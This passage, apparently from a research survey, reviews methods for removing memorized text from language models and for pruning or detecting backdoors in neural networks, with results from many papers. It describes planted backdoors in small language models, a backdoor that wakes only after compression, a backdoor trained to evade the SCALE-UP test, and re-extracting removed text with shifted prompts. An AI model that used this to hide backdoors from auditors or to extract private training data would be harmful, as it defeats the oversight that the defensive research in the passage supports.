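Goodfire's researchers see two possible explanations for the lost arithmetic. The model may have memorized its sums, much as people rely on memorized multiplication tables in mental arithmetic. Or it may have learned a general method that depends on precise components few other tasks use.

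The researchers found that arithmetic problems, like memorized passages, relied heavily on the low-curvature components. Open-book questions relied on them less, and memorized text activated them about 1.6 times as strongly. This explains why deleting the components broke arithmetic, but not how the model had learned it, because arithmetic would be expected to share components with memorized text under both explanations.

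The researchers' arithmetic test used sums of two-digit numbers. There are only 90 × 90 = 8,100 such problems, so a large training corpus could easily contain them all, and a model could answer from memory. Problems with much longer numbers would be a better test, because most of them could not have appeared in training. If the model could solve those before the edit but not afterwards, losing memorized sums could not fully explain the failure.

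The second explanation is possible, because the small networks trained on modular addition used a general method that also broke when experimenters deleted the right neurons. Goodfire mentions earlier research that found features in language models that respond to adding numbers in particular ranges. Such a feature is narrow because it is useful for few texts, but it can apply to sums that were not in the training data.

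The edit also reduced accuracy more on rare facts than on common ones. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original. A model has to learn both kinds of fact from its training data, so memorization alone doesn't explain the difference. The difference fits better with the idea that the edit removes whatever only a few texts depend on.

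Removing recitation does not have to reduce arithmetic ability this much. BalancedSubnet lowered the GSM8K score only from 67.5% to 61.0%, although it left most of the quotations in place. Low-curvature directions can hold deliberate additions as well as memorized text and arithmetic. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses K-FAC to confine new edits to these directions so that it preserves a model's existing abilities.

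### Searching for where a passage is stored

The curvature edit treats memorized passages as a group. To remove a single passage, an investigator would have to know which parts of the model produce it. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, built two tests of methods meant to find those parts.

In one test, researchers chose a small random set of weights in the feed-forward layers and trained only those until the model had memorized a new sentence, so they knew where the sentence was stored. In a model of 6.9 billion parameters with 0.1% of the weight vectors changed, the best method found 82.3% of the corresponding neurons when it could name 0.5% of all neurons. Random guessing would have found 0.5% of them. So these methods work when the text is stored in a small, definite location.

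The other test used passages that models had memorized during ordinary training. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons that the best method selected made the 6.9-billion-parameter model forget, on average, 57.7% of the tokens in the target passage. But those neurons also contributed to its recall of other memorized passages. Chang and colleagues conclude that it remains difficult to pinpoint the neurons responsible for a single passage.

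Sakarvadia and colleagues had more success when they removed many passages together. In the same model, Pythia-6.9B, BalancedSubnet reduced the share of memorized passages that the model recited from 89.3% to 6.5%, while perplexity rose from 19.5 to 22.7. They also adapted the greedy search that had found critical units in image classifiers. This search reduced the share to 1.4%, but it raised perplexity to 34.6 and took about ten hours, compared with four minutes for BalancedSubnet.

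Researchers disagree about which layers matter most for memorization. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) contrasts studies that point to the early layers with one in which switching off attention in the highest layers reduced recitation and preserved performance. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* reports that memorization is spread throughout the Pythia models but strongest in their lower layers. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, intervening on a single attention head was enough to stop it. Goodfire's researchers got their result from late feed-forward layers. These findings can all be correct, because a model produces a passage in many steps, and damage to any one of them may stop it. An intervention can therefore work in layers other than those that store the text.

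Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, give a reason why a model may not store a memorized passage in a single place. They continued training two copies of the same Pythia model on the same data, except that one copy also saw a set of new passages repeatedly. The copy that had never seen the passages could still predict about a quarter of the memorized tokens, because they were likely in context.

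For the remaining tokens, Huang and colleagues copied internal signals from the model that had memorized the passages into the one that had not. This could make the second model produce the next one or two memorized tokens, but not longer stretches. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the signals passed through the second model's own weights, which had learned only ordinary language. A few lower layers depended more on what the first model had memorized, but even there memorization was not fully separate from general language ability. If recitation relies this heavily on general language ability, removing everything it depends on will damage other text too.

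A model may instead rely on memory at only a few points in a passage. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, compared the probability a model gave each token with that given by a similar model that had seen the text less often. The 10% of tokens with the largest advantage accounted for 30% to 89% of the total advantage, depending on the model and data. They therefore left the weights unchanged and altered the model's activations only where a detector responded strongly. This stopped recitation about as well as strong existing methods and, in several settings, did less harm to the model's other abilities.

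### Recovering text after removal

A model that no longer recites a passage may still contain it. Exact recitation is easily disrupted, even in an undamaged model. *Don't Forget!* could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the passages that an earlier study had listed as memorized, probably because of small numerical differences between computing setups.

Huang and colleagues tested three existing removal methods on a small model that had memorized 50-token continuations of 50-token prompts. After applying each method, they tried about 1,000 altered versions of each prompt, moving its starting or ending point or replacing words with similar ones. For two methods based on further training, the altered prompts raised the share of passages they could extract in full from 22% to 56%. Some increase is unsurprising with so many attempts, but someone trying to extract private text could also try many prompts.

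Pruning neurons was more robust. The longest exact match averaged 4 tokens with the original prompts and 14 with shifted ones. However, the pruned model often produced repetitive text, so some of its apparent forgetting came from a general decline in its ability to generate text.

Goodfire's researchers ran a similar test and found that shifting the prompts roughly doubled the average match, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens for the curvature edit and from 4.6 to 9.8 for BalancedSubnet. Both increased figures are still well below the 35 or so tokens seen with the two training-based methods. The researchers do not claim to have removed the memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring them back.

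*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* offers some indirect support for that expectation. In experiments with a 70-million-parameter model, further training on the original kind of data easily reversed the changes from fine-tuning on a narrow set of text. Deleting weight components is a different kind of change, though, and may be harder to reverse.

### Memorized noise and planted triggers

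Sakarvadia and colleagues also compared removal methods on behaviors they had planted. They trained two small four-layer language models on Wikipedia text. For one model, some sequences contained random errors, and for the other, some contained a backdoor, which was a trigger followed by one token repeated to the end. All eleven removal methods they tried cut recitation of the random errors from 13% to less than 1.5%, but ten left the backdoor working at least 93% of the time. The eleventh, BalancedSubnet, removed the backdoor but raised perplexity from 63 to 72.

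This pattern did not hold in a small model trained on number sequences, where five of the same methods reduced the backdoor's success rate to about 1% or less. But in the language model, a test that removed almost all memorized errors would usually have missed a backdoor that still worked nearly every time.

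## Pruning as a test and a cure for backdoors

A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, so the units that implement it may be idle on ordinary inputs. Since 2018, researchers have tried to remove backdoors from image classifiers by pruning idle units or units that are unusually sensitive to small changes. These methods defeat many simple backdoors with little loss of accuracy. They are less useful for detecting backdoors, because an investigator who doesn't know the trigger can see only how the damage affects normal behavior.

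### Pruning the units that clean inputs leave idle

Liu and colleagues designed fine-pruning for a defender who has received a trained network from an untrusted supplier and has some clean, correctly labeled inputs to check it with. The defender runs these inputs through the network and records the average activation of each unit. The defender then prunes units one at a time, from lowest average activation to highest, and measures accuracy on clean inputs after each removal. Pruning stops once this accuracy has dropped by more than a set amount (4% in the experiments). Finally, the defender fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data.

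Liu and colleagues experimented on three backdoored networks: the face-recognition network with the sunglasses trigger, a spoken-digit recognizer triggered by a particular noise pattern, and a traffic-sign detector triggered by a sticky note on the sign. They pruned only the last convolutional layer of each.

The damage curves had roughly three phases. The first units pruned were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, so removing them changed nothing. The next units responded to the trigger but not to clean inputs, and removing them sharply reduced attack success while clean accuracy stayed close to its original level. The last phase removed units the network used for clean inputs, and clean accuracy fell too.

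Pruning alone cut attack success from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. Attack success fell sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's units had been pruned. The backdoors were more fragile to this kind of damage than normal behavior was.

The defender cannot see this difference, because measuring attack success requires inputs that contain the trigger. The defender can plot only clean accuracy, which stays level for a long time and then falls. Networks without backdoors have similar curves, which is why engineers can prune them for compression, so the long level stretch is not evidence of a backdoor. The defender also has to choose when to stop pruning without knowing whether the second phase is over.

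### Why fine-tuning needs pruning first

Fine-tuning on clean data may not be enough to make a network forget its backdoor. The table shows attack success after each treatment. The paper's starting figures for faces and traffic signs are about a point higher in this table than in its account of pruning.

| Network | No defense | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% |
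| Speech | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the speech result to how training updates weights. If a unit outputs zero on every clean input, a small change to its incoming weights doesn't affect the loss, so the gradient for those weights is zero and the optimizer doesn't change them. The backdoor units therefore survive fine-tuning. Pruning removes them, and fine-tuning then repairs the damage to clean accuracy, which ended at most 0.2 percentage points below its original level. Zero gradients can't be the full explanation, though, because fine-tuning alone removed the face backdoor completely.

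The traffic-sign backdoor was harder to eliminate partly because of how the experimenters scored it. It was designed to cause any wrong answer, so they measured attack success as the fraction of clean accuracy that the network lost when the sticky note was present. Every mistake on a sign with the note therefore counted toward attack success, even if the backdoor didn't cause it.

### Backdoors that share units with normal behavior

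Liu and colleagues also built versions of the three networks in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same units. A backdoor doesn't need units of its own, because a trigger can suppress units that clean inputs activate or change how strongly they respond.

Pruning alone then failed. In the face network, clean accuracy fell below 23% before attack success dropped. In the speech network, reducing attack success to 13% now lowered clean accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. In the traffic-sign network, attack success stayed high even as clean accuracy fell.

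Fine-pruning still reduced attack success to 0% for faces and speech, and from 90% to 37% for traffic signs. Fine-tuning could change the weights of the units that the backdoor used because clean inputs also activated those units. In Liu and colleagues' results, fine-tuning alone left attack success at 52% in the speech network, although they say it works as well as fine-pruning against this kind of backdoor.

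Ordinary backdoors can overlap with normal behavior too, even if nobody arranges it. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, removed the units of backdoored image classifiers one at a time and recorded two changes:

clean change = clean loss without the unit − clean loss of the intact network

backdoor change = backdoor loss without the unit − backdoor loss of the intact network

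Backdoor loss measures how far the network is from giving the attacker's chosen answer on triggered inputs. For each of six kinds of backdoor, the networks contained some units whose removal raised both this loss and the loss on normal inputs. Removing such a unit weakens the backdoor but also harms normal performance, so a defender cannot simply sort units into good and bad.

The overlap may be greater when the attacker leaves the training labels correct. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tested such a backdoor in spiking neural networks, which pass signals as timed pulses. The experimenters pruned the units that fired least on clean inputs until clean accuracy had fallen by 4 points. In three of the dataset and network combinations tested, attack success did not change. The two largest reductions were 25 and 28 percentage points, with standard errors of 14 and 27, so they could have come from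 random variation between runs. The paper attributes these results to the network learning the trigger with units that clean inputs already used. The experiment did not include fine-tuning, so it tests only the pruning half of the method.

Liu and colleagues suggested a stronger version of fine-pruning that adds noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise must erase any backdoor, since a network with completely scrambled weights has to relearn everything. They did not say how much noise is enough. Researchers can measure this amount for a known backdoor, but a defender without the trigger would not know when to stop adding noise.

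### Searching for sensitive units

Adversarial neuron pruning does not assume that backdoor units are idle. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, search for small changes to a network's units that do the most harm to its performance on clean inputs. For a unit with incoming signals h, weights w and offset b, the changed output is

φ((1 + δ) w · h + (1 + ξ) b)

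where δ and ξ are the relative changes to the weights and the offset. Every unit has its own δ and ξ, each between −ε and ε. The search looks for the combination that solves

max over δ, ξ of L(δ, ξ)

where L is the loss on clean data. This is a form of worst-case sharpness in which the weights of each unit grow or shrink together. Because the changes are proportional to the weights, rescaling one layer against the next does not affect the result.

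A hypothetical unit shows how this can activate a backdoor without its trigger. Suppose a clean image gives w · h = 2 and b = −2.2. The total is −0.2, so the ReLU outputs zero. If ε is 0.4, the search can increase the weights by 40% and shrink the offset b by 40%. The total becomes 1.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 2.2 = 1.48, which activates the unit. If the unit pushes the network toward the attacker's chosen class, the network may assign the clean image to that class.

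Wu and Wang ran the search on three CIFAR-10 classifiers of the same design: one clean, one backdoored with a fixed trigger, and one backdoored with a trigger that varied from image to image. For the same ε, the backdoored networks always made more mistakes on images without a trigger than the clean network did. Most of these mistakes still assigned the image to the backdoor's target class, while the clean network's mistakes tended toward a different class.

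Planting the fixed-trigger backdoor had also enlarged the target class to 7,250 training images, while every other class had 4,750. Wu and Wang therefore trained another clean network on equally unbalanced data. Its error rate under the search was close to that of the first clean network, so the imbalance did not explain why the backdoored network was more sensitive. A backdoored network with balanced classes showed the same drift toward its target class.

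This is closer to a real test for backdoors than fine-pruning is, because it produces a visible symptom from clean data alone. But clean networks also make mistakes under the search, and their mistakes can also favor one class. An auditor would therefore need to compare the network with similar clean ones to judge whether its error rate, or its preference for one class, is abnormally high.

### From sensitivity to pruning

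To remove the backdoor, Wu and Wang give each unit a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. They choose the masks by solving

min over m of [ α L(m, 0, 0) + (1 − α) × max over δ, ξ of L(m, δ, ξ) ]

The first term keeps the pruned network accurate on clean data. The second keeps it accurate under the most harmful changes to its units, which multiply the weights by m + δ and the offsets by 1 + ξ. Wu and Wang set α, which balances the two terms, to 0.2. The masks all start at 1, and the optimizer alternates between finding harmful changes and adjusting the masks to withstand them. The defender then prunes every unit whose mask is below a threshold, also 0.2, without fine-tuning.

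Learning one mask per unit takes little data. The ResNet-18 classifier in the main experiments has about 11 million parameters but only 4,810 units, and Wu and Wang used 500 clean images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The search for sensitive units was essential, because when they optimized the masks without the harmful changes, no mask came close to zero and attack success stayed high throughout.

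A more thorough search can make the method worse. Against a backdoor called Blend, which mixes a faint noise pattern into the whole image, the method removed 233 units after a one-step search with ε = 0.4, leaving 0.5% attack success. After a ten-step search with the same ε, it removed 296 units but left 31.3%. Wu and Wang explain that strong changes make too many units sensitive, so the backdoor units no longer stand out. But when ε was 0.1, more steps reduced attack success from 65.2% to 0.9%.

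Some backdoors depend on very few units. In a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, pruning two units in the second layer cut attack success from nearly 100% to 0.4%, with clean accuracy at 99.0%. Pruning 150 units in a later, fully connected layer left attack success at 4.4% and lowered clean accuracy to 92.5%. Wu and Wang suggest that the units most closely tied to a simple trigger tend to be in the earlier layers.

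### Six attacks on CIFAR-10

Wu and Wang compared the two pruning methods on six backdoors, using the same 500 clean images. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Backdoor | Attack success before | After fine-pruning | After adversarial neuron pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets: small fixed pattern in one corner | 100.0% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Blend: faint noise over the whole image | 100.0% | 65.4% | 0.5% |
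| Varying trigger, one target class | 98.5% | 20.7% | 0.9% |
| Varying trigger, several target classes | 92.9% | 32.4% | 0.9% |
| Corner patterns, training labels left correct | 99.9% | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| Faint wave pattern, training labels left correct | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by an average of 2.0 percentage points, and adversarial neuron pruning lowered it by 1.5. Fine-tuning alone at a high learning rate also removed most of the backdoors, leaving 10.2% attack success on Blend and less than 3% on the others, but it lowered accuracy by 7.0 points.

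Fine-pruning's poor result on Blend came largely from the shortage of clean data. Attack success after fine-pruning was 0.4% with 5,000 clean images and nearly 100% with 50. With 50 images, adversarial neuron pruning still kept attack success below 6% on all six backdoors, although clean accuracy fell to between 85.7% and 89.5%. A backdoor may therefore survive fine-pruning because the defender had too few clean images to remove it, rather than because it is more deeply embedded.

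### Damaging clean skills to expose the target class

Later defenses use a different kind of damage to look for the target class. In Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, a 2026 conference paper, the defender trains the network to increase its loss on a small batch of clean images until its accuracy is close to random guessing. According to the paper, this suppresses the ordinary units much more than the backdoor ones. The defender then gives each class c a score:

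s(c) = average of log p(c) over the clean images

where p(c) is the probability that the damaged network gives to the class. The class with the highest score is the suspected target. Yang and colleagues report that this picked the right class in every case they tested, across several network designs and datasets.

The procedure returns a class for any network, because some class must have the highest score. Its perfect record shows that it can find the target of a backdoor that is known to exist, but not that it can tell a backdoored network from a clean one. An auditor would need to know how far the top class's score exceeds the others in clean networks damaged in the same way.

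Li and colleagues do include a rule for deciding whether a network has a backdoor. In a clean network trained with weight decay, units with larger weights tend to matter more for clean accuracy. Backdoor units break this pattern because some of their weight serves the backdoor, so they are larger than their contribution to clean accuracy would suggest. The method measures the rank correlation between each unit's size and its clean change, before and after training that raises the clean loss. It flags a network if

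correlation after ÷ correlation before ≤ a chosen threshold

The idea is that this training shrinks all the units of a clean network at a similar rate, which preserves the ranking. In a backdoored network, the ordinary units shrink faster than the backdoor ones, and the correlation weakens. Because the measure is a ratio, each network is partly its own baseline. The threshold still has to be set using networks already known to be clean or backdoored, and the method depends on the network having been trained with weight decay or something similar.

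### Do backdoors make minima sharper?

If a backdoored network is easier to disturb, the reason may be that it ended training in a sharper minimum. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023) conjectured in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* that having to fit both clean and triggered data forces a backdoored network into a region where the loss on clean data curves more sharply. In CIFAR-10 networks, they found that the largest curvature in any direction and the Hessian's trace (the total curvature) were both higher in backdoored networks than in a clean one.

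Curvature also fell when the experimenters removed the backdoor. A network with the BadNets backdoor started with a largest curvature of 574 and 100% attack success. Fine-tuning the whole network on clean data reduced the curvature to 4.4 and attack success to 4.9%. Fine-tuning only the last layer with an ordinary optimizer left curvature at 556 and attack success at 98.3%. Fine-tuning the same layer with an optimizer that takes curvature into account reduced them to 2.8 and 1.9%.

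Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues tracked curvature during training in a follow-up paper, *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024). Backdoored and clean networks were hard to tell apart early on but differed clearly after about 100 passes through the data, when both clean accuracy and attack success had leveled off. They also applied adversarial neuron pruning to the BadNets network, which lowered the largest curvature from 574 to 8.4. That reduction is less surprising than the one from fine-tuning, because the pruning method chooses its masks to make the network withstand small changes.

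The 2024 paper adds a theorem in support of the conjecture. The theorem assumes that the loss on every training example and the gradient of that loss both change at a limited rate as the weights move. If moving the weights a distance d can change the gradient by at most L × d, the curvature cannot exceed L. The theorem states that the value of L for the backdoored network's overall loss equals the value for triggered examples, L_b, which is larger than the value for clean examples, L_c.

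Karim and colleagues infer that backdoored networks reach sharper minima, but the theorem does not establish this. L_b and L_c are upper limits on curvature, and a network with a higher limit could still reach a flat minimum. Assuming that these limits are finite is also demanding. In the two-weight network that illustrated the rescaling objection, curvature has no upper limit unless the weights stay within a fixed region.

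The measurements raise some of the same doubts as earlier work on flatness. Neither the largest curvature nor the trace is corrected for the scale of the weights. The backdoored CIFAR-10 networks in the 2024 paper were also less accurate (88.3% to 94.1%) than the clean one (95.2%). If they were also less confident on clean training images, that alone could have raised their curvature.

One experiment suggests that flatness and the backdoor directly conflict. When Karim and colleagues penalized sharpness while planting the BadNets backdoor, the strongest penalty cut attack success from 100% to 76% and clean accuracy by only about 1 point. But a backdoor that works 76% of the time is still dangerous, so a flat minimum would not be good evidence that a network is safe.

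### Results in recent benchmarks

By 2024, researchers were testing backdoors and defenses on a much larger scale. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a widely used benchmark, reports results for 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defense, across four network designs and four datasets. In 2025, Abad, Krček and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses in a paper also titled *SoK*, like the 2023 survey of memorization. They found that fine-pruning was the third most common baseline for new defenses. More than 73% of defenses had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet. In over 3,000 experiments of their own, the effectiveness of defenses varied substantially with the setup.

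Yang and colleagues compared fine-pruning with newer methods. Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) makes the network unlearn its clean task, learns masks that recover the task, and prunes the units this process exposes as suspicious. Li and colleagues' magnitude-based neuron pruning (MNP) identifies units that are too large for their contribution to clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues' own method, logit-margin repulsion (LMR), trains the network to give the suspected target class lower scores on clean images from other classes. It then prunes the connections to that class that changed most and fine-tunes the network. The table shows averages over nine backdoors on CIFAR-10 and seven on ImageNet.

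| Method | CIFAR-10 attack success | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | ImageNet attack success | ImageNet clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 96.8% | 95.6% | 94.2% | 82.5% |
| Fine-pruning | 24.6% | 89.3% | 11.7% | 76.1% |
| RNP | 13.6% | 93.0% | 1.4% | 79.6% |
| MNP | 3.4% | 93.2% | 1.0% | 80.2% |
| LMR | 0.5% | 95.0% | 0.7% | 82.3% |

Fine-pruning's average remaining attack success on CIFAR-10 is close to the 21% it left across Wu and Wang's six backdoors in 2021. Two backdoors account for most of the CIFAR-10 average. Fine-pruning left 100% attack success on DFST, which an attacker plants through the network's internal representations, and 69.6% on a backdoor whose trigger varies with the image. It left an average of about 7.5% across the other seven. RNP also failed on DFST, leaving 99.9%, while MNP left 20.2%.

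Results for the same backdoor vary widely between studies. After fine-pruning, the Blend attack still succeeded 9.4% of the time in this comparison, but 65.4% of the time in Wu and Wang's. Both studies used a small amount of clean data and the same type of network, but the training settings and the strength of the backdoor probably differed. The evidence for language models is less encouraging. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) reports that several kinds of pruning left 30% to 38% of triggered inputs misclassified in a sentiment task.

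Adversarial neuron pruning has also performed worse in tests by other researchers. Karim and colleagues tested it in 2024 on 14 backdoors in CIFAR-10 networks, with 10% of the training data poisoned. After pruning, the attacks still succeeded between 2.0% and 25.8% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by an average of 4.6 points. The BadNets attack succeeded 6.9% of the time, compared with the 0.5% that Wu and Wang reported when they poisoned 5% of the images from other classes. On ImageNet, attack success after pruning was between 6.7% and 13.5%.

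Even these scores may overstate how well the method works. In *TARE*, an audit of BackdoorBench, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) point out that the benchmark chooses the pruning threshold for adversarial neuron pruning by checking attack success on triggered test images, which a real defender would not have.

### Comparing with a clean twin

Xu and colleagues also question how benchmarks measure the cost of removing a backdoor. The usual figure is the drop in clean accuracy when a defense is applied to a backdoored network. Some of that drop might happen to any network. They therefore train a clean twin with the same data, settings and random seed, but with the poisoned images replaced by the originals, and run the same defense on it. (BackdoorBench does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so the twins there contained up to ten poisoned images, too few for a working backdoor.)

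Adversarial neuron pruning also lowered the accuracy of the clean twins in the BadNets experiments, by 2.5 percentage points, and by 6.4 when Xu and colleagues chose the threshold without using attack success. Fine-pruning lowered a clean network's accuracy by 3.8 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data, but by only 0.3 points when the defender had all of it. An auditor who saw a network lose 3 points of accuracy under one of these methods could not infer that it had contained a backdoor.

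The comparison also showed that people misread some of the benchmark's results. For three of its sixteen attacks, BackdoorBench keeps the learning rate constant instead of lowering it toward the end of training. The resulting networks are less accurate than they should be, so fine-tuning improves their accuracy, which makes it seem that removing the backdoor does too. Xu and colleagues changed only the learning-rate schedule and tested three defenses that involve fine-tuning, including fine-pruning. When they lowered the rate during training for clean twins of networks with one of the affected backdoors, an average accuracy gain of 1.8 points after the defenses became a loss of 0.8. When they kept the rate constant for twins of BadNets networks, a loss of 0.5 points became a gain of 2.1.

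The audit also shows that results from one setup may not hold in another. With BackdoorBench's own code, fine-tuning removed the BadNets backdoor from all 11 networks and reduced attack success to an average of 1.5%. Xu and colleagues built a separate setup with a different version of the network and half the poisoning rate. There, the same fine-tuning settings left attack success at 37% and removed the backdoor from only one network in eight.

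### Backdoors that pruning activates

Pruning can also activate a backdoor. Yang and colleagues tested one that stays inactive until someone prunes the network for compression. Pruning half the network raised the attack success rate from 0.4% to nearly 100% and lowered clean accuracy from 90.9% to 81.7%.

Fine-pruning was a poor defense against this backdoor. When the experimenters applied it to the full network and then pruned half of the resulting network, attack success was still 83.0%. MNP reduced attack success to 4.7%, and LMR reduced it to 1.5%.

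Testing the full network would reveal almost no sign of this backdoor, even with the right trigger. After pruning, clean accuracy alone would show only an ordinary loss of about 9 points, so a tester would have to try the trigger on the pruned network to detect the change. A network that its owner plans to compress is therefore best tested after compression.

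## Backdoors that withstand damage or return after it

Pruning often disables a backdoor before doing much harm to the network's normal behavior. With other kinds of damage, the network starts to misclassify ordinary images but still gives the attacker's answer when the trigger is present. Several detectors therefore test a single input by disturbing either it or the network, and treat an unchanged answer as a sign of a trigger.

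### Amplifying a network's signals

Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *IBD-PSC*, damage a network through its batch-normalization layers. In a trained network, such a layer converts an incoming signal a into

b = γ(a − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

where μ and σ² are the signal's mean and variance, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are numbers learned in training. Multiplying γ and β by 1.5 makes b 1.5 times as large. Hou and colleagues do this to the last such layer, then to the last two, and so on toward the input, so the amplification builds up.

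They first tried this on CIFAR-10 classifiers with 20 of these layers. One network was clean, and the others had backdoors triggered by a small corner pattern (BadNets), a slight warping of the image (WaNet) or a 16-degree rotation. In the clean network, which had not learned to respond to the triggers, amplification lowered confidence in the original answer at almost the same rate for images with and without them. In the backdoored networks, confidence fell for ordinary images but hardly changed for triggered ones.

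To turn this into a detector, the defender needs the network and 100 clean, labeled images. The defender amplifies more and more layers until the network gets over 60% of these images wrong. The defender then makes five damaged versions, the first with that many layers amplified and each of the others with one more than the last. For a new input that the original network assigns to class c, the score is

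score = average of p(c) over the five damaged versions

where p(c) is the probability given to class c. The detector flags the input if the score exceeds 0.9. An input therefore raises an alarm only if its answer survives damage that ruins most ordinary answers.

### Why amplification favors the target class

Hou and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a simplified network, in which the signals for each class form a Gaussian cloud. The backdoor's target class has to include triggered images from every other class as well as its own images, so they argue that its cloud must be the widest. A point far from all the centers is most likely to belong to the widest cloud. Amplification pushes signals outward, so enough of it makes the network assign every input to the target class. This changes the network's answer for ordinary images from other classes but not for triggered images,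 which it already assigned to the target class.

An invented example with a single signal shows the effect. Suppose the signals for cats have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and those for the target class have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A signal of 3 clearly belongs to a cat. Multiplying it by 1.5 gives 4.5, and "cat" is still about eight times as likely as the target class. Multiplying by 1.5 again gives 6.75, which makes the target class nearly twice as likely as "cat".

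The experiments only partly fit this account. Hou and colleagues multiplied the parameters of one layer at a time by 100,000, testing three layers and four backdoors. In ten of the twelve combinations, at least 94% of clean images moved to the target class. In the other two, only 29% and 0.4% did.

The theorem also implies that amplification should leave the network's answer unchanged on clean images of the target class, causing false alarms. With the milder amplification that the detector uses, this often didn't happen. In the BadNets network, the detector flagged only 0.2% of clean target-class images. The answer for such images tended to shift to a class that is hard to learn, such as cats, and Hou and colleagues call this shift unexpected. But in the WaNet network, the detector flagged 69.2% of them. The method's success in the BadNets network must therefore have some explanation besides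 the one in the theorem.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Hou and colleagues tested the detector against 13 backdoors on CIFAR-10. The AUC for separating triggered inputs from clean ones was between 0.94 and 1.00. For seven of these backdoors, it averaged about 0.97 on traffic signs and 0.99 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

On networks without backdoors, the detector flagged 2% to 3% of clean CIFAR-10 images, 6% to 7% of traffic signs and less than 0.4% of the ImageNet images. The paper attributes the higher rate for traffic signs to overfitting on simple images, which can make ordinary answers hard to change too.

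Even a false-alarm rate of 2.5% could cause problems if attacks are rare. If 10 of every 10,000 inputs carry a trigger and the detector catches them all, it will also flag about 250 clean inputs, so 96% of its alarms will be false. The detector also raises alarms on clean networks, so one flagged input doesn't show that the network has a backdoor.

*RPP* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned samples in imbalanced datasets, reports much more variable results for IBD-PSC. In three sets of tests, the method caught 99.4%, 91.2% and 51.7% of BadNets inputs, with false-positive rates of 4.5%, 14.1% and 17.8%. Its near-perfect scores may therefore depend on the setup.

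### Amplified pixels

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier detector, alters the image rather than the network. It multiplies all the pixel values by numbers such as 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capping them at the maximum brightness. The score is the share of these brightened copies that get the same label as the original. The method needs only the network's labels, so a customer of an online service could use it without access to the weights.

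Across six backdoors, SCALE-UP had an average AUC of about 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Guo and colleagues also prove that triggered images keep their label under amplification, but they treat the network as a system that classifies inputs by their similarity to training examples. The proof covers the case in which poisoned training images become as common as clean ones, but attackers usually poison a small share.

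The cap on pixel brightness limits SCALE-UP. Hou and colleagues point out that multiplying the pixels of a black-and-white image doesn't change it, so it keeps its label even without a trigger. Brightening can also hide a white trigger by turning the area around it white. In their tests on CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP flagged 19% to 29% of clean images outside the target class and 54% to 94% of clean images in it.

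Guo and colleagues also trained a backdoor specifically to evade their test. The test's AUC fell to 0.467, slightly worse than guessing, which shows that a backdoor can be made less resistant to the kind of disturbance the test uses. However, this backdoor also became much less resistant to random noise. Small amounts of noise in the image greatly reduced its attack success but had little effect on the ordinary version.

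### Switching off random units

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PSBD*, use random damage to find poisoned images in a training set. They train a network on the suspect data without dropout, then apply dropout when running it, so that each run switches off a different random set of units. For an image that the intact network assigns to class c, they calculate

drop = p(c) with all units on − average p(c) over several runs with dropout

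The method uses a dropout rate at which about 80% of the images in a clean comparison set change class. It flags any training image whose drop is smaller than that of three-quarters of the comparison images.

At a suitable dropout rate, most clean images changed class in both a BadNets and a WaNet network, nearly always to the backdoor's target class. Almost no triggered images changed class. Across seven backdoors, the method caught an average of 99.4% of poisoned images on CIFAR-10, 95.5% on traffic signs and 92.9% on Tiny ImageNet. It also flagged 12% to 19% of clean images on average. If 5,000 of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images are poisoned, it would remove nearly all of them along with about 6,100 clean ones. That many false positives may be acceptable when cleaning a training set, but not when screening inputs to a working system.

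Triggered answers withstand random damage much better than answers memorized from shuffled labels did in Morcos and colleagues' experiments. Both come from false labels, but triggered answers are probably more robust because they follow one regular pattern instead of being thousands of separate exceptions.

Li and colleagues explain the result by what they call neuron bias. During training, parts of the network come to favor certain classes, and when dropout removes the details of an image, this bias determines the answer. They show that the network's final activations for an image with and without a trigger differ clearly at first but become almost identical under dropout. This evidence fits their explanation but comes from only one pair of images.

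A shift in predictions toward one class under dropout is not evidence of a backdoor either. In a clean network, about 60% of the training images whose predicted class changed under dropout were reclassified as cats. On Tiny ImageNet, clean images in backdoored networks mostly moved to a class other than the backdoor's target class.

The choice of measurement also matters. The researchers first measured how much the network's confidence varied from run to run. This worked for BadNets, but confidence on triggered WaNet images sometimes varied at least as much as on clean ones.

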